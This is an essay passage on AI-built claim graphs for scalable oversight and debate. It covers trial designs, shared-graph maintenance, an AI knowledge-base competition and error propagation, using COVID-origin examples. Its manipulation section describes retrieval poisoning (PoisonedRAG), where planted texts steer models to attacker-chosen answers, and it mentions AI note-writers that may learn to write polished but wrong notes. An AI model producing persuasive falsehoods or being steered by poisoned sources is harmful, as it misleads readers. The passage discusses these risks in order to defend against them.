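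In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work through their disagreements together before a weaker judge decides. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. The result supports the idea of narrowing a dispute before the judge sees it, though the judges did not get a graph. In *GRASP* (2026), a model scores how strongly each argument in a debate attacks each of the others, and the system uses the resulting graph to rank the arguments. Its example debates are about policies, such as abolishing the minimum wage, so there is no correct verdict to compare with the ranking. In the four examples, 57% to 65% of all possible attacks were strong enough to count, and a graph that dense would do little to narrow a dispute.

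A direct test could use old disputes whose answers are now known, though not to the judges. Everyone would work from the same sources and have the same amount of time. The organisers would assign judges at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | The transcript of an ordinary debate |
| 2 | The claim graph, with no debate |
| 3 | An ordinary written summary of the sources, then a debate about the cruxes |
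| 4 | The claim graph, then a debate about the cruxes |

Comparing groups 4 and 1 would test the whole proposal. If group 2 did as well as group 4, the debate would have added nothing beyond the graph. If group 3 did as well as group 4, shared notes and a short list of cruxes would have been enough without the graph.

The organisers should record each judge's opinion at the start. Otherwise, Carro and colleagues argue, they could mistake what judges already knew for an effect of the debate. In that study, about 58% of the human judges were right after an ordinary debate. If the new format raised this to 70%, the experiment would need about 250 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one verdict per judge. Across four groups, that is 1,000 people, about twice as many as in all five of Carro and colleagues' experiments combined. Detecting a rise of only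 five points would take about 1,500 judges in each group.

The organisers should also plant errors in some of the graphs and count how many the debaters and judges catch. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes checks that let a false claim through even when done properly from checks that a person does wrongly. Planted errors would help to measure both kinds of failure. Some graphs should come from one side, some from both sides and some from a neutral organiser, to find out how much the builder affects the verdict. Several pairs of debaters should also argue from the same graph before different judges. If the judges' verdicts varied as much as they do in ordinary debates, the graph would not have made debate more repeatable.

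## Keeping an analysis usable by other people

A claim graph made for one debate saves work in the next only if strangers can understand it, correct it and add to it. According to Sourbut and Jacobson, most of the notes and private wikis that people build with AI suit a single investigator but are hard to combine with other people's work and seldom survive hostile scrutiny.

### What the next user needs

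Two teams can combine their graphs only if they use the same file type, the same scale for rating claims, the same meaning of "supports" and the same permanent label for each source. If one team gives each claim a probability and the other rates claims from 1 to 5, a program can copy a rating of 4 across but cannot determine whether it means 80%. If the teams label sources differently, one paper may enter the graph twice and be counted as two.

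Each entry also has to make sense out of context. HowTruthful is a website where users rate statements from 1 to 5 and list arguments for and against them. Its developer explains in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) that every statement has its own page, so "it looks blue" has to become "the sky looks blue". An entry saying that "half had no known link" would be useless to someone who did not know which patients it referred to.

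Later users also need a history of changes, because they may want to know what an entry said when an earlier debate relied on it. *Nobody Needed a Bribe* (Hart, 2026) corrects allegations, repeated in Hart's newsletter in 2023, that the CIA had paid six analysts to abandon the lab-leak view and that Anthony Fauci had secretly visited its headquarters to influence them. A CIA officer has since testified that the analysts "were not bribed", and the agency's declassified files describe a 40-minute video call but no visit.

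It is better to keep the allegations in the graph, each marked with the date and reason for its withdrawal, because deleting them would hide that people argued from them for almost three years. Hart still suspects that the CIA rewarded analysts unevenly, because the same officer said that someone who favoured natural origin got four times the award that the lab-leak analysts received. That is a separate claim and should have its own entry.

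The format must also let people disagree without deleting each other's work. Owkin, a biotech company, describes a hackathon team that built a knowledge base about smell receptors in cancer. The team named it Discordance because it keeps conflicting findings visible, whereas most AI systems would average them into one answer. HowTruthful users can now reuse someone else's tree of arguments and rate each statement differently without changing the original.

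### Keeping up with new evidence

Somebody also has to update the graph. Weissman's *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026), a new calculation published in October and revised in November, concludes that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. Anyone who had built a graph on his earlier analysis would now have to decide what to do with both analyses.

Replacing the old odds with the new ones would be a mistake, because the new paper compares different hypotheses. It compares a broad version of natural origin with a specific kind of research accident, defined by earlier work and grant proposals. Its summary lists six important observations but omits the market cluster, which was central to Miller's case against Wilf. The two calculations also share an author and much of their evidence, so someone updating the analysis carelessly could count them as independent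 support for a leak.

The standing of an old source can change too. *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a 2020 paper in *Nature Medicine*, argued that the virus was natural. Lyons-Weiler (2026), in *Names Missing from the COVID “Proximal Origins” Paper*, reports that the director of the US National Institutes of Health wrote to the journal on 18 November 2026, asking it to investigate whether the paper had properly credited all contributors and to consider a correction or retraction. For now, a graph should mark the paper's attribution as challenged. Even a retraction on those grounds would weaken claims about the authors' independence much more than claims about the virus's genes, so a program should not mark everything from the paper as false.

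Processing 20 new papers a month with AI would cost $36 a year at the $0.15 a paper that Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues reported. If a person spent an hour checking each paper, the checking would take 240 hours a year, or six weeks of full-time work.

### How one error spreads

Miller slightly overstated the result of the hospital investigation when he said that none of the 92 possible early patients in Wuhan had COVID-19. Imagine that an AI enters Miller's version in a graph, nobody notices, and three debates use it:

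1. A debate about the virus's origin relies on the entry to reject early spread in Wuhan.
2. A debate about Italian wastewater asks whether apparent traces of the virus from December 2019 were real. One side says they must be contamination, since the earlier debate showed that the virus was not yet spreading, and the judge agrees.
3. A new debate about the origin treats the rejection of the Italian traces as further evidence against early spread.

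The error is now being used as evidence for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of early spread start at 1 to 1 and the hospital investigation should lower them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The overstated entry lowers them to 1 to 10, or 9%. If the judge in the third debate then counts the Italian result as another factor of 3 against early spread, the odds fall to 1 to 30, or about 3%.

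Shared errors also make agreement between debates less informative. Suppose that each of ten pairs of debaters has a 5% chance of getting some point wrong. If they work independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in 10 trillion. If all ten take the point from one graph, the chance is 5%. The expected number of mistaken debates is the same in both cases, but with a shared graph, ten matching answers provide no more evidence than one. An organiser testing whether debate is repeatable could easily mistake this agreement for a successful result.

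But one correction can also reach all ten debates if they link to the entry instead of copying it. A program can then list every conclusion that depended on the old version, and people can decide which to review. Without such links, corrections often don't reach the work that relied on the error. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed citations of a clinical trial report after it was retracted for falsified data. Of the 112 citations whose wording they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction.

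### The Epistemic Case Study Competition

The most direct attempt to get people to build reusable analyses is a 2026 competition run by the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit concerned with how society handles powerful technologies. FLF set aside about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases that other people could extend. Sourbut and Jacobson announced the competition on 4 June, and entries closed on 19 July. Entrants could submit a written procedure, a working tool, or a format for sharing and maintaining analyses. They could also submit comparisons of existing methods or critiques of promising ones, though these were less likely to win the biggest prizes.

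Of the three test questions, *Judging Criteria* describes the origin of COVID-19 as a curated debate, the collider black hole as a confident answer resting on complex evidence, and the health effects of eggs as an ordinary question that people still contest. A method that suits one may fail on another. A table with a column for each side fits COVID-19 fairly well. But hardly anyone argues that the collider is unsafe, so the task there is to find what the safety argument depends on and where it is weakest. The answer about eggs may differ between readers, so a format with room for only one answer would not work.

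The judges had seven criteria:

1. **Epistemic uplift:** whether the entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case.
2. **Generalizability:** whether it works on questions of different shapes, including ones outside the competition.
3. **Compounding and shareability:** whether another team could extend its results.
4. **Scalability:** whether it improves with better models, more computing power or more contributors.
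5. **Methodological transparency:** whether other people can repeat and criticise the method.
6. **Adversarial robustness:** whether it withstands biased readers and misleading sources.
7. **Insight contribution:** whether it changes how the judges think about the problem.

Entries had to be clearly better than an ordinary AI research tool working on the same question. Judges were instructed to try each tool on something they were curious about, and to prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished one with an obscure method. Prizes ranged from $5,000 for a "promising" entry to $50,000 for a "transformative" one.

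These criteria are sensible but rely on the judges' impressions. None requires a score on questions with known answers, so an entry could make people feel better informed without making them more accurate. Judges were also expected to read only about ten pages of each entry closely. Entrants chose which part of a large knowledge base judges would see first, although judges could look elsewhere.

FLF gave Lewis one of its awards, $5,000 in the "promising" tier, for instructions that let an AI agent turn documents and YouTube videos into HowTruthful arguments. Each statement taken from a video links to the moment the speaker made it. Lewis had always refused to add AI to HowTruthful because he wanted people to decide what was true. FLF's distinction between structuring an argument and assessing it persuaded him that AI could do the tedious work of structuring.

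Some judges found the interface charming and others did not. The judges also wanted "a bit more meat on the backend" so that many people could use the system together. The entry worked only with private opinions stored on the user's own device, so it lacked much of what other people would need to reuse an analysis. Lewis has since let paying users publish a whole tree of arguments with one click.

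This is modest progress. The award shows that a lone developer can build something experts consider worth funding, but neither Lewis nor the judges' published comment on his entry gives any measure of whether users reach better conclusions. A contest that allows about six weeks for entries also can't show whether anyone will maintain them. FLF could test this by giving a winning knowledge base to a different team a year later, along with the new evidence, and timing their update. A third team could start from nothing for comparison.

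### Shared records that people already maintain

Medicine has the closest equivalent to an updated claim graph. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and a living systematic review keeps adding new ones. Ordinary reviews can go out of date quickly. Shojania and colleagues (2007) examined 100 of them and found that new evidence made an update necessary within two years for 23% and before publication for 7%.

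AI could greatly reduce the work of updating an analysis. Cao and colleagues (2025) used language models to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, in two days. They estimate that people would have needed about 12 years of work to do the same. In their tests, the system extracted data correctly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for human reviewers. But medical reviews usually combine studies of similar design to assess whether a treatment works. The evidence about COVID-19's origin ranges from viral genes to intelligence memos, and no standard form covers both.

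Wikipedia shows that volunteers can maintain a very large shared record, even on subjects they disagree about. It keeps every version of every page, and editors argue about changes on a separate discussion page. Shi and colleagues (2019) found that politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles than groups who leaned the same way, which is encouraging for a graph that both sides of a dispute would edit.

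Wikipedia's volunteers are better at catching crude errors than plausible ones. Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007) estimated that editors repaired 42% of damage almost immediately. Yet one user of the Chinese edition wrote more than 200 articles, with references, about invented events in medieval Russian history, and nobody noticed for about a decade, until a novelist did in 2022. False claims with references in a graph would look just as credible if nobody opened their sources.

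Wikipedia also has to settle on one text for each article, which gives opponents something to fight over. Community Notes avoids some of this by requiring approval from people who usually disagree before it publishes a note. The notes that pass tend to be accurate. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. But the rule also limits coverage. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of notes had never been published.

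A claim graph could use this rule for questions that Wilf and Miller might both be able to answer, such as whether Wilf's entry states his argument fairly. If the rule were applied to the question of whether the virus came from a laboratory, the entry would probably never be filled in.

In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, which people still rate. Li and colleagues (2025), who proposed this arrangement, warned that AI might submit more notes than people could rate, or learn to write polished notes that seem helpful but are wrong. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) showed that people often fail to notice errors in persuasive text, which makes the second risk serious.

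### Manipulation

People will want to manipulate a graph that influences decisions. They can do this without access to the graph by planting sources where its AI will find them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2024) added five misleading texts for each target question to a database of millions. The models they tested then gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. Newer models may be harder to fool, but AI that collects evidence from the open web still needs some protection.

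Tracing where each source got its information helps, because 50 web pages that repeat one press release should count as one source. A graph can also hold new material from unknown publishers in a separate area until someone has checked it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes tracking how reliable each speaker has been on a given topic and warning readers about those with poor records. This would expose careless speakers, but a patient manipulator could be accurate about small matters for years and then lie about an important one.

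Mass submissions need a different defence. Organisers could require contributors to check two existing entries for every one they add, so that checking increases as the graph grows. They should plant errors in some of those entries to catch contributors who approve everything. Requiring both sides to accept a change also makes fake accounts less useful, though an attacker could have some of them pose as members of the other side.

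Interested parties should be allowed to edit the analysis. Wilf and Miller each had $100,000 at stake and knew the evidence better than almost anyone. They should be able to add claims and challenge each other's, with their interests stated beside every change, but not delete each other's entries.

### Relying on similar models

Many graphs will probably depend on the same few AI models to find sources, build links and check the results. If each of three models misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of the errors each model misses are also missed by the other two, at least 10% get through, and adding more models with the same blind spot will not bring that below 10%.

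The sources may share that blind spot too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles. An AI looking for confirmation of a claim may therefore find it in text that a similar model wrote. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI's work will become obsolete, and that badly aligned AI could cause "epistemic drift". They propose technical systems for recording provenance, along with AI whose claims other people can test and refute.

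Provenance works best as a defence when it leads back to something no model wrote, such as a blood test or a recording of the debate. It does little if it leads only to another AI summary. Using models from different developers should help somewhat. People should also keep checking random samples even after the error rate looks low, because a change of model can introduce new kinds of mistake.

### Whether people will use it

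Sourbut and Goldhaber, who proposed the three-layer design, think distribution and uptake may be the biggest challenge. They know of many earlier projects that were too ambitious and achieved little. Scott Alexander similarly objects that few people want an app for arguing.

They hope that search engines, chatbots and encyclopaedias will draw on the lower layers, which they do not expect many people to look at directly. Forethought's similar idea of "community notes for everything" would add context to misleading material anywhere online, using context that a large share of readers find helpful. Readers would not have to learn a new tool or even know that a claim graph existed.

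This is a plausible way to reach readers, but it would not provide enough people to maintain the graphs. About 200 people joined the competition's online forum, and Lewis says that some have stayed and kept improving their work. That may be enough people to develop tools, but it is far too few to maintain graphs on hundreds of disputes, especially since each graph needs informed people from opposing sides.

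Sourbut and Goldhaber are probably right that these projects are most likely to fail through lack of use. But a popular graph with a serious error would be more harmful than an unused one, because it could mislead millions of people through chatbots that never show where their answers came from. Developers should therefore establish how accurate a graph is before they try to spread it widely.

They could start with organisations that need answers and can pay for upkeep. FLF intends to use such tools itself and thinks good ones could affect how it spends millions of dollars a year. It also expected to offer further funding to most winners of $50,000 prizes. High-stakes debates could also fund some of the upkeep. If the organisers of a debate like Wilf and Miller's held back 5% of the $200,000 pool, the resulting $10,000 would buy 200 hours of checking at $50 an hour, which is most of what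 the graph would need in its first year.
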